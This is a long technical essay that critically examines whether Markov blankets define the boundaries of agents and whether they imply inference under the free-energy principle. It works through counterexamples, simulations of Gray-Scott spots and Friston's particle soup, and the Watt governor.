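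The main theorem concerns a system of n variables. Suppose that no product Q_ηi H_iμ is larger in size than h, and that the products are independent random quantities with an average of zero. Divide a pair's index by h(n − 1), its largest possible value. The probability that the result is larger in size than ε is then less than

2e^(−(n−1)ε²/2)

This falls very quickly as n grows. Sakthivadivel concludes that weak blankets are ubiquitous in such systems and that the original conjecture holds in the limit of infinitely many variables.

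The second conclusion doesn't follow from the bound. The theorem limits the average size of the terms, but conditional independence requires their sum to be zero. In 10,000 coin tosses, the difference between heads and tails is typically about 100. That is only 0.01 per toss, and this average shrinks with more tosses, but the difference tends to grow. Similarly, for a system of 10,001 variables, the theorem shows that an average of 0.1 is practically impossible. It doesn't rule out an average of 0.01, because its bound on the probability is then above 1. Over 10,000 terms, that average would add up to 100h.

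The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that the products average to zero. Sakthivadivel defends it by arguing that rapid exchanges between a system and its surroundings tend to average out, so most of the solenoidal terms should vanish on some slower timescale. Sakthivadivel says this describes a particular class of complex systems, not physical systems in general.

Perfect separation would be unrealistic because organisms eat, excrete and replace their own material, so a weaker kind of blanket makes sense. Sakthivadivel therefore asks for independence only between the variables one wants to measure, on the timescale relevant to them. But the index doesn't show which pairs of variables remain dependent or how important those pairs are.

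A thousand separate copies of the weather, wall and thermometer illustrate this. Of the million pairs of one outdoor temperature and one thermometer, 999,000 are exactly independent because they span different copies. The blanket index is less than a ten-millionth of its maximum, so this is an excellent weak blanket. Yet every thermometer has a partial correlation of −0.039 with the outdoor temperature in its own copy. The boundary's present state leaves a total of 1.1 bits of information unaccounted for. With a million copies, that total would be about 1,100 bits, even though the relative index would be smaller still.

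The copies also undermine Heins and Da Costa's argument about size. They point out that if Q and H consist mostly of zeros, the nonzero entries will rarely line up in a large system, so the sum will usually be zero. If two lists of 10,000 entries each have ten nonzero entries in random places, the chance of any overlap is about 1 per cent. But the places aren't random in a system with local interactions. An inside variable and an outside variable next to the same patch of boundary both have links to that patch. Such pairs are the most likely to leak, and adding distant variables doesn't make them less likely to.

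The weak result supports the claim that, in large systems that meet the assumptions, the dependence between a typical inside variable and a typical outside variable is small compared with what it could have been. Ramstead and colleagues cite the result in support of their stronger view that essentially all physical systems have Markov blankets.

### Replacing the present with a history

If the inside and outside remain dependent because of the boundary's past, the natural fix is to condition on that past as well. Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022) argue in *Embracing sensorimotor history* that there is rarely any reason to expect the inside and outside to be independent given only the current sensory and active states. Given the whole history of those states, however, they are independent under mild assumptions.

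The one-way chain passes this test. Given the starting temperatures and the wall's complete temperature record, the thermometer's reading depends only on its own noise, so today's weather adds no information about it. This holds even if the couplings are strong and asymmetric. A recent record is nearly as good as a complete one, because the wall's temperatures from more than five time units ago have less than 1 per cent of the total weight.

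The same reasoning works for any system with the right pattern of couplings, as Friston and colleagues show in their path formulation. One can write the probability of a complete trajectory as a product of factors, each giving one variable's next small movement in terms of the variables that influence it. Suppose the noises are independent and no variable responds directly to both the inside and the outside. Then no factor contains both η and μ, and once the boundary's path is fixed, the product separates:

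p(η path, μ path | b path, start) = p(η path | b path, start) × p(μ path | b path, start)

The proof fails if a boundary variable responds to both sides. Suppose that η and μ fluctuate independently, each decaying at rate 1, and that both drive the boundary:

db/dt = η + μ − b + noise

The path of b shows how fast b is changing, so it determines db/dt + b, which is η + μ plus noise. This makes b's path a collider, like that of the middle bead in the row of three. The correlation between η and μ is −0.14 given only the present value of b and −0.15 given b's entire history up to now, so in this case a longer record makes the dependence slightly stronger.

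This is why the sensory and active states must be separate. The two may influence each other, sensory states may drive the inside, and active states may drive the outside, because none of these influences makes one variable respond to both the inside and the outside. The mathematics of paths requires this division into sensing and acting, although it might seem borrowed from biology.

The conditions for a blanket over paths are also hard for real boundaries to meet. When fluid presses on both faces of a patch of membrane, the patch's position responds to both sides, so that position can't belong to such a blanket. A finer description might separate the patch into an outer layer that senses and an inner layer that acts, but only if neither layer responds directly to the fluid on the far side.

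Defining the blanket over paths makes it easier to guarantee but less informative. Such a blanket follows from the pattern of couplings and the independence of the noise, so finding one reveals nothing about the part beyond those two facts. It also depends on the boundary's history rather than its current state. A cell's membrane doesn't keep a complete record of its past, so the inside and outside might still be dependent given the membrane's current state. For independence at a single moment, Friston and colleagues still require constraints on solenoidal flow.

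## Can such a boundary be found around something that moves, grows or divides?

In all the examples so far, the boundary has consisted of the same variables throughout. The middle bead is always the boundary, wherever it is. But grasshoppers jump, cells replace the molecules of their membranes, and bacteria divide, so a fixed list of variables may stop matching their boundaries.

The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski (2023), in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, set out an argument by Sam Eisenstat that Markov blankets must fail as boundaries for agents. Suppose that each variable in a physical model describes one small region of space at one moment. If something stays still or follows a predictable path, we can draw a boundary around the regions where it will be. But an agent usually changes course in response to what it meets. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from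 Abram Demski* gives the example of a grasshopper that may hop in either of two directions. A boundary around both landing places also encloses some empty air, and one around only the places where the grasshopper is certain to be leaves it out after the hop.

The problem gets worse with time. Suppose the grasshopper hops one place to the left or right every second, depending on what it sees. Over ten hops it could occupy 66 combinations of place and time, and it will occupy 11 of them. A boundary that is sure to contain it must include all 66, so five-sixths of what it encloses is empty. Over 100 hops the empty proportion rises to 98 per cent.

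Whether a set of variables is a Markov blanket depends on the model's probabilities, not on any one outcome, so watching which way the grasshopper goes doesn't help. If we knew the value of every variable, no uncertainty would be left, and any set of variables would count as a blanket. We could instead build a model with one variable for the grasshopper's state at each moment, wherever it is, but then we would already have located the agent and wouldn't need a blanket to find it.

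The argument assumes that each variable describes a place. If each variable describes a particle instead, a fixed list of particles can follow the grasshopper through a hop, but not through a summer, because the grasshopper's particles change as it eats, grows and sheds its skin.

### Boundaries calculated from the physical variables

John Wentworth commented that Demski's idea of a Markov blanket was too narrow. A blanket can be any quantity calculated from the model's variables, not just a set of those variables, as long as the inside and outside are independent given that quantity. Demski's example is the temperature and lighting at the surface of an agent's skin. These depend on the whole physical model in a complicated way, because the agent's position determines which regions supply the values. Demski accepted the point and marked the post as no longer endorsed.

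Wentworth thought that Eisenstat's argument still exposed a gap, because choosing the right quantities seems to require knowing where the agent is. Demski disagreed, arguing that someone can know that conditions at the skin form a blanket without knowing where the skin is.

Wentworth is right at least that the agent's position can matter. Suppose the grasshopper is equally likely to hop left or right, keeps count of its hops in each direction, and flattens the grass wherever it sits. After ten hops, its position can be worked out from either its internal count or the flattened grass, so the two share about 2.7 bits of information. Its skin temperature accounts for none of that shared information. The blanket must therefore include the grasshopper's position as well as conditions at its surface.

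Demski was still concerned about causation. When a blanket consists of variables in a causal graph, the arrows show what enters and leaves, but a quantity calculated from variables all over the graph has no arrows of its own. For example, warming the air and moving the grasshopper into the sun could both raise the temperature at its skin, but they would have different effects on everything else. This matters for Critch's measures of leakage, which need a boundary with inputs and outputs. Critch describes the boundary as "dynamic" in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, and a commenter on Demski's post pointed out that its location can depend on the state of the world. Another commenter suggested building a simpler causal model in which every intervention corresponds consistently to interventions in the detailed one. Such a model would restore the inputs and outputs, but someone would still have to find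 it.

The neuroscientist Jeff Beck argued in the discussion that blankets can move and can exchange matter with their surroundings. Beck added that blankets alone don't define objects, because every variable has one and the overlap of any two blankets is another blanket. The overlap isn't always a blanket, however. A commenter drew a three-by-three grid with arrows running right and down, in which the blankets of the two top corners share only the node between them. Knowing that node doesn't separate the rest of the grid into independent parts. But Beck is still right that there are far too many blankets to pick out objects without something more.

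### Letting the labels move

*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) proposes simplicity as the extra principle. Earlier work on the free-energy principle had required a thing's boundary and interior to consist of the same elements at all times. Beck and Ramstead object that this excludes a flame moving along a fuse, yet counts any arbitrary stretch of the fuse as a thing. Their method looks for the division that gives the simplest description of how the whole system changes.

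The input is a record of measurements over time for each small element of the system, such as a particle or a point on the fuse. The user also sets the maximum number of objects and the number of large-scale variables that describe each. For one object, these variables summarise the environment (η), the boundary (b) and the interior (μ), and they change according to

η′ = A₁η + A₂b + noise

b′ = A₃η + A₄b + A₅μ + noise

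μ′ = A₆b + A₇μ + noise

where a prime marks the next time step, the A's are coefficients to be estimated, and constants are left out. The environment and interior never appear in each other's equations.

At each moment, each element also has a label that assigns it to the environment, boundary or interior. The label determines which large-scale variable the measurements of that element reflect. Labels can change, but not directly from environment to interior or back. A molecule of food must therefore spend some time as part of the boundary before it becomes part of the cell's interior.

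The algorithm estimates the large-scale variables from the current labels, then the labels from those variables, then the coefficients, and repeats. It scores each solution by its negative variational free energy, which penalises unnecessary complexity. Beck and Ramstead run the algorithm at least ten times on each system and keep the solution with the highest score. The algorithm outputs a map of labels that changes over time and equations for the large-scale variables.

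The free energy here belongs to the observer's model, not to the object. Beck and Ramstead claim that labelling something as an object reduces the observer's surprise, and they contrast this with the usual claim that things minimise surprise. They don't claim that the labels have any deeper significance.

They tested the method on four simulations. In three of them, it looked for a single object:

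| System | Object | Boundary | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's cradle (five hanging balls that knock together) | the swinging balls | balls in the instant of collision | the balls at rest |
| A burning fuse | the burning zone | its front and back edges | burned and unburned fuse |
| The chaotic Lorenz system | the moving point when near one side of its orbit | the point when crossing over | the point when near the other side |

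The best result is for the burning fuse. The algorithm learned from 200 simulated flames, each recorded at 200 places and 800 points in time. Its labels followed a flame along the fuse, and the labelled object disappeared when the flame went out. This counters Friston's 2013 view that a flame can't have a blanket. Some runs labelled the burned section as the object instead, but they had lower scores.

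The other results are harder to interpret. An older method based on forces always chose the middle ball of the cradle as the object, however the balls moved. The new method follows the motion, but its second most common solution treats the resting balls as the boundary, a ball swinging on one side as the object, and a ball swinging on the other side as the environment. In *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, the philosopher Andy Clark argues that it is normal to find several possible boundaries, and that in biological agents the boundary picked out by the Markov property is neither unique nor stationary.

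The Lorenz system has only one moving point, which can't have an interior and an environment at the same moment. The labels therefore distinguish phases of its motion rather than parts of a system. Something similar happened in the fourth simulation, in which a disordered cloud of particles organises itself into a nucleus and a membrane. The algorithm could use up to eleven objects and used five: the cloud, two stages of the membrane and two stages of the nucleus. It treated a membrane that changed shape as a new object, which makes it awkward to follow one organism as it grows.

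The method also can't show that a system has a blanket. Its equations assume no direct links between environment and interior, so the algorithm finds the best description that includes a blanket, even if a description without one would fit better. Beck and Ramstead acknowledge that their version is unreliable for prediction, because it treats the dynamics as linear and lets the labels change independently of the large-scale variables. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* extends the algorithm with requirements for what the object must do, and these alone determine the boundary when the data are completely uninformative.

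### Measuring the strength of a boundary

Another response is to treat separation as a matter of degree. Possati (2025), in *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*, defines the blanket density at a point in space as

ρ = 1 − I(μ;η|b) / I(μ;η)

Two circles drawn around a point define an inside (within the smaller circle), a boundary (the ring between the circles) and an outside (beyond the larger circle). The point's score is the fraction of the information shared by the inside and outside that the boundary accounts for. Calculating this score at every point produces a map, so nobody has to decide in advance where the objects are.

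For the chain of weather, wall and thermometer with a driving rate of 1, the density is 0.95, which fits the earlier finding that the leak is small. With a driving rate of 5, it is −0.54, because conditioning on the wall's present temperature increases the dependence. Possati acknowledges that values can fall outside the range 0 to 1, and usually replaces any value below 0.001 with 0.001. This keeps later calculations stable, but it gives a boundary that accounts for none of the dependence the same value as one that increases it.

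Possati also uses density to set how fast an agent can reduce its free energy. The speed is proportional to 1 − ρ, so inference stops where the density is 1, supposedly because the inside and outside are no longer coupled. But a density of 1 means only that the boundary accounts for all the information the two sides share. In the chain of two faulty copiers, the density is 1, yet the last copy provides 0.32 bits about the original. Density reasonably measures how well a boundary separates two sides, but not how much one side can learn about the other.

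### A test on spots that reproduce

Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, measured this dependence in a simulation of things that move, grow, divide and die. The Gray–Scott model describes two chemicals that spread and react in a flat dish. One molecule of the substrate, U, and two of the activator, V, react to produce three of V. With u and v for their concentrations, the equations are

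∂u/∂t = D_u∇²u − uv² + F(1 − u)

∂v/∂t = D_v∇²v + uv² − (F + k)v

The ∇² terms describe diffusion, uv² is the rate of the reaction, F is the rate at which fresh substrate arrives, and F + k is the rate at which the activator disappears. With suitable values, the activator gathers into round spots that lengthen and split in two. The spots compete for substrate, and those that don't get enough die. The median lifespan was 555 time units for spots that died and 1,265 for spots that divided.

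Pearson simulated the dish on a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and outlined the spots again in every frame. The program first separated high concentrations of activator from the background and marked each peak. Where spots touched, it treated the peaks as basins filling with water and drew a border wherever two pools met. It then merged pieces that overlapped too much to be separate spots. A typical spot had a radius of about 21 pixels. The main run produced 96,315 spot observations from 500 frames.

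For each observation, the inside was the average activator concentration in the spot's core, and the outside was the average in a ring 24 pixels wide just beyond its edge. The boundary state was the flux, the net amount of each chemical diffusing across the edge.

One of the three criteria Pearson tested from Friston's account is that the boundary should change slowly compared with the states it separates. The spots move slowly, typically by about 3 per cent of their radius in the time the background chemistry takes to settle. But the flux changed more slowly than the inside but not than the outside, so the result on the strict criterion was unclear.

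Another criterion is a difference between sensing and acting. In every observation, substrate flowed in and activator flowed out. This is weak evidence of such a difference, because the program defines a spot as a place with a lot of activator, and substrate is scarce there, and chemicals diffuse from high concentrations to low ones. Each flux also depends on both sides of the edge, so neither is purely an input or an output.

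The spots failed the most important criterion, conditional independence. The correlation between inside and outside was −0.240, and it was still −0.190 after Pearson removed what flux could predict. Flux therefore accounted for 38 per cent of the variance shared by the two sides. Another 2,500 runs, in three groups, gave 38 to 40 per cent.

A correlation measures only linear dependence, so Pearson also estimated mutual information. The last column applies Possati's formula to the results, without replacing negative values:

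| Known about the boundary | Dependence between inside and outside | Blanket density |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.075 nats | – |
| flux of both chemicals | 0.130 nats | −0.73 |
| concentrations of both chemicals at the edge | 0.061 nats | 0.19 |

Conditioning on flux made the dependence 73 per cent stronger. The linear result was different, perhaps partly because the linear test used a single combination of the two fluxes, which are almost perfectly correlated, while the other test used both. When Pearson used both fluxes in the linear test, the remaining correlation was larger.

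Pearson explains this by treating flux as a collider, like the bell that rings when two coins match. Diffusion across an edge depends on the difference between the concentrations on either side. Someone who knows that the inside is 3 units higher can work out from an inside concentration of 5 that the outside is at 2. This can't be the whole explanation, because it would make the two sides rise and fall together for a given flux, whereas the remaining linear correlation is negative. The comparison with edge concentrations is better evidence, because these describe the state of the boundary itself. Conditioning on them reduced the dependence by only 19 per cent.

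The failure doesn't seem to result from how Pearson drew the outlines. A simpler method with a fixed concentration cutoff gave a similar rise, from 0.086 to 0.148 nats. Neither crowding, fluctuations across the whole dish, nor permanent differences between spots explained the dependence. The dependence was weakest in young spots and about four times stronger in older ones, so it seems to build up during a spot's life.

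### A thicker boundary

Pearson then asked how much of the surroundings the boundary would have to include. The new boundary consisted of the flux and summaries of both chemicals in a band around the spot, and the outside was a ring beyond the band. As a control, Pearson repeated the test on discs of the same size in places without a spot.

| Width of the band | Dependence for spots | Dependence for empty discs |
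|---|---|---|
| 0 pixels (flux only) | 0.173 nats | 0.217 nats |
| 8 pixels | 0.092 nats | 0.018 nats |
| 16 pixels | 0.032 nats | about 0 |
| 24 pixels | about 0 | about 0 |

A band about as thick as a spot's radius therefore removes nearly all the measured dependence. This supports the idea that short-range interactions produce blankets, provided the blankets can be thick. But the empty discs have blankets too, so conditional independence here is a property of the chemical field and doesn't distinguish a spot that reproduces from an empty patch of the dish. The only difference specific to the spots is that their dependence extends about 8 pixels further, which makes their blankets thicker.

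All these results use averages instead of the full pattern of concentrations. By a version of the data processing inequality, averaging the inside and outside can't create dependence between them, as long as the outlines don't depend on the values being averaged. So if the averages are dependent given the flux, the full patterns must be at least as dependent. The finding that the inside and outside remain dependent given the flux is therefore fairly secure, although they might be independent given a more detailed description of the edge.

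The inequality does not similarly support the finding that the thick band works, because two averages can be independent even if the patterns behind them are not. The test shows that the band accounts for the dependence between the average concentrations inside and outside, but finer details of the two regions might still share information.

The test also applies to single moments. A blanket over histories wouldn't pick out the spots either, because any closed curve drawn in the dish would have such a blanket. Pearson also notes that the theory assumes noisy systems, whereas these equations contain no noise.

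### The 2013 soup

Friston's 2013 simulation is the best-known example of a blanket emerging among moving things. It contains 128 particles, each with a position and three chemical states that follow the Lorenz equations. Particles influence each other's chemistry when they are within a distance of 1, but a randomly chosen third of them can't influence the chemistry of others. Particles repel each other strongly at close range, attract each other when their chemical states are similar, and drift towards the centre.

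After 2,048 seconds of simulated time, Friston made a table, A, of which particles had been close enough to interact at least once in the last 256 seconds. From this he calculated

B = A + Aᵀ + AᵀA

where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. The three terms follow Pearl's recipe for a blanket. Friston then used the principal eigenvector of B, which gives each particle a score for how well it belongs to the most interconnected cluster. The eight particles with the highest scores became the inside. The matrix B picked out their blanket of 38 particles, and the other 82 were the outside.

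The procedure would select eight well-connected particles, a number Friston chose, in any crowd like this one. Their neighbours would surround them simply because only nearby particles interact, so the picture looks like a cell, with a small core wrapped in a protective layer. The labels stay with particular particles, so the blanket can move with the cluster but can't exchange material with its surroundings.

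Friston inferred from the missing links in the table that the inside and outside were independent given the blanket. He used a recipe that Aguilera and colleagues warn is unsafe when influence runs in loops, as it does here. He did test whether the inside and outside were dependent. He used the chemical states of the eight inner particles to predict the movement of each outer one, then repeated the analysis with the outer particles' movements reversed in time, which destroys any real connection. Five of the 82 predictions were better than the best one in the reversed data. The inner particles therefore carried some information about the outside, but Friston never tested whether any of it remained once the states of the 38 blanket particles were known. Pearson's spots failed that test with flux and edge concentrations.

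Friston also stopped the inner, sensory and active particles, one group at a time, from influencing their neighbours' chemistry. Each time, the cluster broke up and its inner particles scattered. Chemical signals between the particles therefore helped hold the cluster together, but they could do this whether or not the blanket made the inside and outside independent.

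## Does a Markov blanket make the inside infer the outside?

In *Life as we know it* (2013), Friston argued that if a part has an exact Markov blanket, its internal states will appear to have solved a problem of inference, because they encode the right probabilities for what is outside. He first wrote the motion of the internal and active states as a slope of surprisal. He then claimed that free energy can replace surprisal in these equations, for some belief q about the outside that depends only on the internal states, and called this the free energy lemma. From this he concluded that q must match the true probabilities of the external states.

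*A technical critique of the free energy principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) gives counterexamples to all three claims. Each counterexample is a linear system that has both the pattern of couplings the theory requires and a Markov blanket, so the failures don't come from a missing blanket.

### Where the 2013 argument fails

In one of these systems, the inside drives the active state and the active state drives the outside:

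dη/dt = −η − a/2 + noise

da/dt = −a + 0.87μ + noise

dμ/dt = −μ/2 + noise

There is also a sensory state, but it has no links to anything. The 2013 equations describe the motion of a using only the slope of surprisal with respect to a. This gives an average motion of −0.75a + 0.43μ, but the true average motion is −a + 0.87μ. The difference is solenoidal flow between the active and internal states, which the 2013 equations leave out. Friston's 2019 monograph put this term back, but Biehl and colleagues found another system for which the 2019 equations also fail.

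The free energy lemma fails in an even simpler case. Let the active state drive the outside, and let nothing else influence anything:

dη/dt = −η + a/2 + noise

Every other variable decays towards zero at rate 1, with its own noise. Given a, the external state averages a/4. A belief that depends only on μ can't follow a, so the divergence D between the belief and the true probabilities changes with a, which adds an unwanted slope to free energy. If the belief is always centred on zero, moving down the slope of free energy would return the active state to zero about 6 per cent faster than it really does. Centring the belief on any other function of μ wouldn't remove the discrepancy.

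The lemma was supposed to cover every system that met its conditions, so a system whose inside has no links to anything counts against it, even if it is obvious that such an inside can't infer. The lemma also fails in the system where the inside drives the active state. Under the 2019 equations, the motion of a requires a belief whose centre rises by 0.58 for each unit of μ, but the motion of μ requires a different rate, so no belief can satisfy both.

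Even where the lemma holds, the belief can be badly wrong. Friston reasoned that if D has no slope with respect to the active and internal states, it must be at its minimum, and so the belief must be correct. But a quantity that has no slope anywhere is flat, and it can be flat at any height. Biehl and colleagues show this with a system equivalent to the row of four beads, with springs half as stiff. Given the sensory bead's position s, the left bead has a bell-shaped distribution centred on s/2 with a variance of 1. Let q be a bell curve of the same width that is always centred on 101. Then

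D = (101 − s/2)²/2

which involves neither a nor μ, so the lemma holds. If s is 2, the left bead is at 1 on average and D is 5,000 nats. The supposed belief is wildly inaccurate, and it doesn't depend on the position of the right bead, which is supposed to encode it.

A 2014 version of the argument, which also tracks velocities, accelerations and so on, has the same problem, because one can build a counterexample to it from independent copies of the counterexamples above. The critique doesn't affect models whose designers build in a free-energy-minimising agent from the start, such as the simulated handwriting arm. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2021), the published version of the critique, adds that the errors don't conclusively rule out the general ideas behind the principle.

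### Whose state holds the belief?

Friston, Da Costa and Parr replied in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*. They granted that some of the criticisms were correct and that the early proofs were incomplete, but denied that this undermined the principle. Their main correction was that the expected internal state given the blanket, not the actual internal state, encodes the belief. The 2013 paper had not specified which one did.

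This avoids the counterexamples to the lemma. Biehl and colleagues accept that their technical critique doesn't apply to the newer version, but regard it as a considerably different theory. They also point out that the blanket alone determines the expected internal state. When the middle of three beads is at 2, the expected position of the right bead is 1, wherever that bead actually is. An observer who knew the steady state could calculate the "belief" from the blanket without observing the internal state. By the data processing inequality, the actual internal state can't share more information with this belief than the blanket does, so it is unclear why we should attribute the belief to the inside.

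Friston, Da Costa and Parr also accepted that D has no upper limit, but argued that its size doesn't matter. If D is the same everywhere, adding it to surprisal leaves the gradients unchanged, so the system moves identically. This is correct about the motion, but it is a poor defence of the claim that the inside has beliefs about the outside, because a belief that is wrong by 5,000 nats then counts as much as an accurate one.

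Their thermometer example has the same difficulty. The outside is the surrounding temperature, the sensory state is the temperature of the mercury in the bulb, the active state is the mercury's volume, and the internal state is the height of the column. One can describe the thermometer as a physical object responding to heat, or as something that infers the temperature. But the column would move in exactly the same way if the wrong numbers were painted on the glass. Its motion doesn't determine which temperature a given height stands for, so someone has to supply the scale.

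### Exact and approximate inference

The reply offers two ways to supply it. The first, which Friston and colleagues also use in their 2022 account, is to define q as the true distribution. The inference is then exact whatever the system does, so no observation could count against it. This definition also leaves open how the internal states encode the distribution.

The alternative is to choose a particular form for q, such as a bell curve whose centre depends on the expected internal state. The inference is then only approximate, and D may vary between blanket states. If it does, the system's motion no longer follows the slope of free energy exactly. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* therefore describes such a system as "approximating approximate Bayesian inference", and acknowledges that nothing guarantees D is constant.

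If the principle is read as exact inference, it applies very widely because it is true by definition. The claim is more substantial if the principle is read as approximate inference, since one can measure how closely a chosen belief follows the outside, but the principle doesn't guarantee a close match.

### The average flow leaves out the past

Aguilera and colleagues raised the separate objection that the equations in several central papers treated two different quantities as equal. The first is the average flow at a given blanket state, which is how fast the outside is changing, averaged over all the moments when the boundary is in that state. The second is the rate of change of the expected state, which is how fast the expected external state, calculated from the boundary, changes as the boundary moves.

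Their example has one external variable and one boundary variable:

dη/dt = −η + 1.2b + noise

db/dt = −η − b + noise

With Γ = 1 for both, the variance of b is 0.955 and its covariance with η is 0.045. The expected external state is therefore 0.048b. When b is 1, the average flow of η is −0.048 + 1.2 = 1.15, so η is rising on average. But b is falling at an average rate of 1.05, so the expected external state is falling at a rate of 0.048 × 1.05 = 0.05.

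The two rates have opposite signs, and one is 23 times the size of the other. Apart from the noise, the system spirals in towards zero. If the average flow governed the expected state, that state would instead move away from zero faster and faster. The average flow gives the wrong motion because it combines all the moments when b is 1, regardless of how the system got there.

This example has solenoidal flow between the outside and the boundary, which the strictest version of the theory excludes. Excluding it doesn't solve the problem, as the three beads show. When the middle bead moves from 2 to 2.4, the right bead's expected position moves from 1 to 1.2. The expected state moves whenever the boundary moves, although the right bead's average flow is zero at every boundary position. The expected state is also always at the minimum of free energy, so it never descends toward that minimum.

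Aguilera and colleagues also simulated larger systems with weak couplings and compared the true expected external state with a variable that followed the average flow. This variable accumulated errors from the noise and drifted away from the expected state, even when the noise was very small. To a first approximation, the two agree only if there is no noise and the part is affected by its surroundings without affecting them.

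### Inference only on average

Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accepted this result. They traced the confusion to unfortunate notation in an earlier paper, which used a symbol for the rate of change of the expected state to mean the average rate of change. They argued that the principle had never depended on the two being equal.

This leaves the weaker claim that inference appears only in expectation, which Friston, Da Costa and Parr had already made. They compared this to how neuroscientists study the brain's response to a sound or a flash. Researchers average many recordings because each one is noisy, and they don't conclude that the response is less real.

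The comparison isn't quite right. Researchers align the recordings to the moment of the stimulus, so their average shows how the response develops over time. An average at a given blanket state mixes moments that had quite different pasts, so it can show what the inside is typically like when the blanket is in that state, but not how the inside got there.

Aguilera and colleagues also answer that the synchronisation map connects expected states, not average flows. The weaker claim therefore needs a new map between the flows of the inside and the outside, and a unique one often won't exist. They compare the claim with the statement that a population of organisms maximises its fitness on average. Even if that statement is true, it is little help in predicting what any one organism will do next, because that depends on the organism's own history.

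Ramstead and Sakthivadivel also point out that the synchronisation map relates the minimum for the inside to the minimum for the outside without making their paths alike. As an analogy, imagine a field of arrows that all point to the centre of a page. If you rotate every arrow by a quarter-turn, the field circulates around the centre instead. Both fields are zero at the centre, but only the original arrows lead there. They conclude that the principle doesn't settle whether systems really minimise free energy or whether we can merely describe them as doing so.

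### Correlation, description and mechanism

Much of the disagreement comes from using "inference" for three different claims. The weakest is that the inside is correlated with the outside. This can be measured, and it is true of the outer beads in the row of three, but a blanket doesn't guarantee it, as cutting a spring showed. We can also describe such a correlation without calling it inference. *The anticipating brain is not a scientist* argues that one can accept the free-energy principle and explain it through the dynamic coupling between an organism and its environment, without treating perception as hypothesis-testing.

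A stronger claim is that one can describe the system as if it held beliefs and revised them. This requires a rule that assigns a belief to each expected internal state, and the synchronisation map, where it exists, provides one. The strongest claim is that the system contains a mechanism that computes beliefs. A navigation computer, for example, may store an estimate of a ship's position and the estimate's uncertainty, and use both when a new reading arrives. An engineer could find these quantities in its memory and change them. The derivation of the free-energy principle does not show that a part with a Markov blanket contains such a mechanism.

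### The Watt governor

The difference between a description and a mechanism is easiest to see in a device whose workings we know completely. James Watt's centrifugal governor kept steam engines at a steady speed. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and raise the arms, which partly closes the steam valve and slows the engine. Philosophers have often used the governor as an example of control without internal representations.

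Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, nevertheless described the governor in terms of active inference. They wrote a generative model of the steam engine and derived equations in which the governor's "perception" and "action" reduce prediction error. They concluded that such a model is an observer's description and need not exist inside the device.

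A simplified governor shows how this works. Let w be the engine's speed above its target and h the height of the arms above their usual position, in units such that a steady excess speed of 10 raises the arms by 10. With plenty of friction, the arms approximately obey

dh/dt = w − h

If we treat h as an estimate of w, half the squared prediction error is F = (w − h)²/2. The downhill slope of F with respect to h is w − h, so the arms move exactly as they would if they were revising an estimate to reduce free energy.

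But one could equally treat half the height, m = h/2, as the estimate, and add a prediction that the engine runs at its target speed:

F = (w − m)²/2 + m²/2

The downhill slope with respect to m is w − 2m, which is again w − h, and m changes at half that rate, so the same motion reduces this free energy too. Suppose the engine runs steadily at 10 above its target and the arms settle at 10. Without the added prediction, the governor "believes" that the excess speed is 10, and the arms have merely measured it. Adding the prediction lowers the belief to 5 and leaves an error that closing the valve reduces, so the governor appears to have a goal. The arms move the same way under both descriptions, so watching them can't settle which is right.

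Neither description predicts anything about the arms that the equation for h didn't already predict, because we constructed each F to reproduce that equation. The language of inference can still help someone design a governor. If the speed readings are noisy, for example, the designer can use statistical estimation theory to calculate how much friction would give the most accurate estimate. An existing governor may have a different amount of friction.

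The claim that the governor computes beliefs does make a new prediction. Suppose the belt driving the spindle begins to slip at random, so that the spindle's speed becomes a poorer guide to the engine's. A mechanism that tracked how reliable its readings were would start to respond less to them. The governor's arms respond to the spindle just as before, because their weight and friction haven't changed. Someone could defend the description by saying that the governor's model now includes the wrong amount of noise, or by redefining its beliefs to fit the new steady state. But either adjustment would come after the result, and only a model chosen beforehand could have predicted it.

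## Does the free-energy description make agents of too many things?

An active-inference description can fit the governor, a device that has no beliefs. Several papers nevertheless treat such a fit as a sign of agency. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) contains the sentence about "rudimentary" agents that Bruineberg and colleagues criticise. Kirchhoff and colleagues reason that a part with low average surprisal keeps returning to the states that a statistical model of it makes probable. Statisticians call the probability of data under a model the evidence for that model, so the part seems to be gathering evidence "for its own existence". Friston made an even broader claim in 2013, that life is inevitable.

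Friston, Wiese and Hobson (2020), in *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness*, extended the idea to minds and called the result Markovian monism. It holds that there is fundamentally only one type of thing, with one type of irreducible property, and that if a system with a Markov blanket has mental properties, it has them partly because of the blanket. They start from the fact that one can read an internal state in two ways. In the three-bead example, the right bead's position has a probability of its own, and it also stands for a belief about the left bead.

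*Bayesian theories of consciousness*, a review of the field, summarises Markovian monism as the claim that sentience follows from having a Markov blanket. "Sentience" here means only responsiveness to sensory impressions, and the blanket includes sensory states by definition. Friston, Wiese and Hobson don't conclude that everything with a blanket has a mind. They point out that we could ascribe to a lectern the belief that doing nothing is the best way to persist, but it wouldn't actually have that belief. They favour a physicalist interpretation, partly because some of the alternatives would imply that single cells have minds.

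### Pebbles, pendulums and flames

The objection to the broad claim about agents can be set out as an argument:

1. We can describe anything with a Markov blanket as inferring the state of its surroundings and acting on them.
2. Anything that fits this description is at least a rudimentary agent.
3. Pebbles and pendulums have Markov blankets.
4. Therefore, pebbles and pendulums are rudimentary agents.

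Van Es and Kirchhoff (2021), in *Between pebbles and organisms*, consider a pebble. Its sensory states are the effects of pressure and temperature on its surface, its active states include the heat it releases, and its internal states describe the minerals inside. The surface molecules could also be the sensory states and the layer beneath them the active states, which gives the same order as the row of four beads. A pebble may even meet the condition more easily than an organism, because sparse coupling guarantees a blanket at thermal equilibrium, and a pebble can be at equilibrium with its surroundings while a living thing can't.

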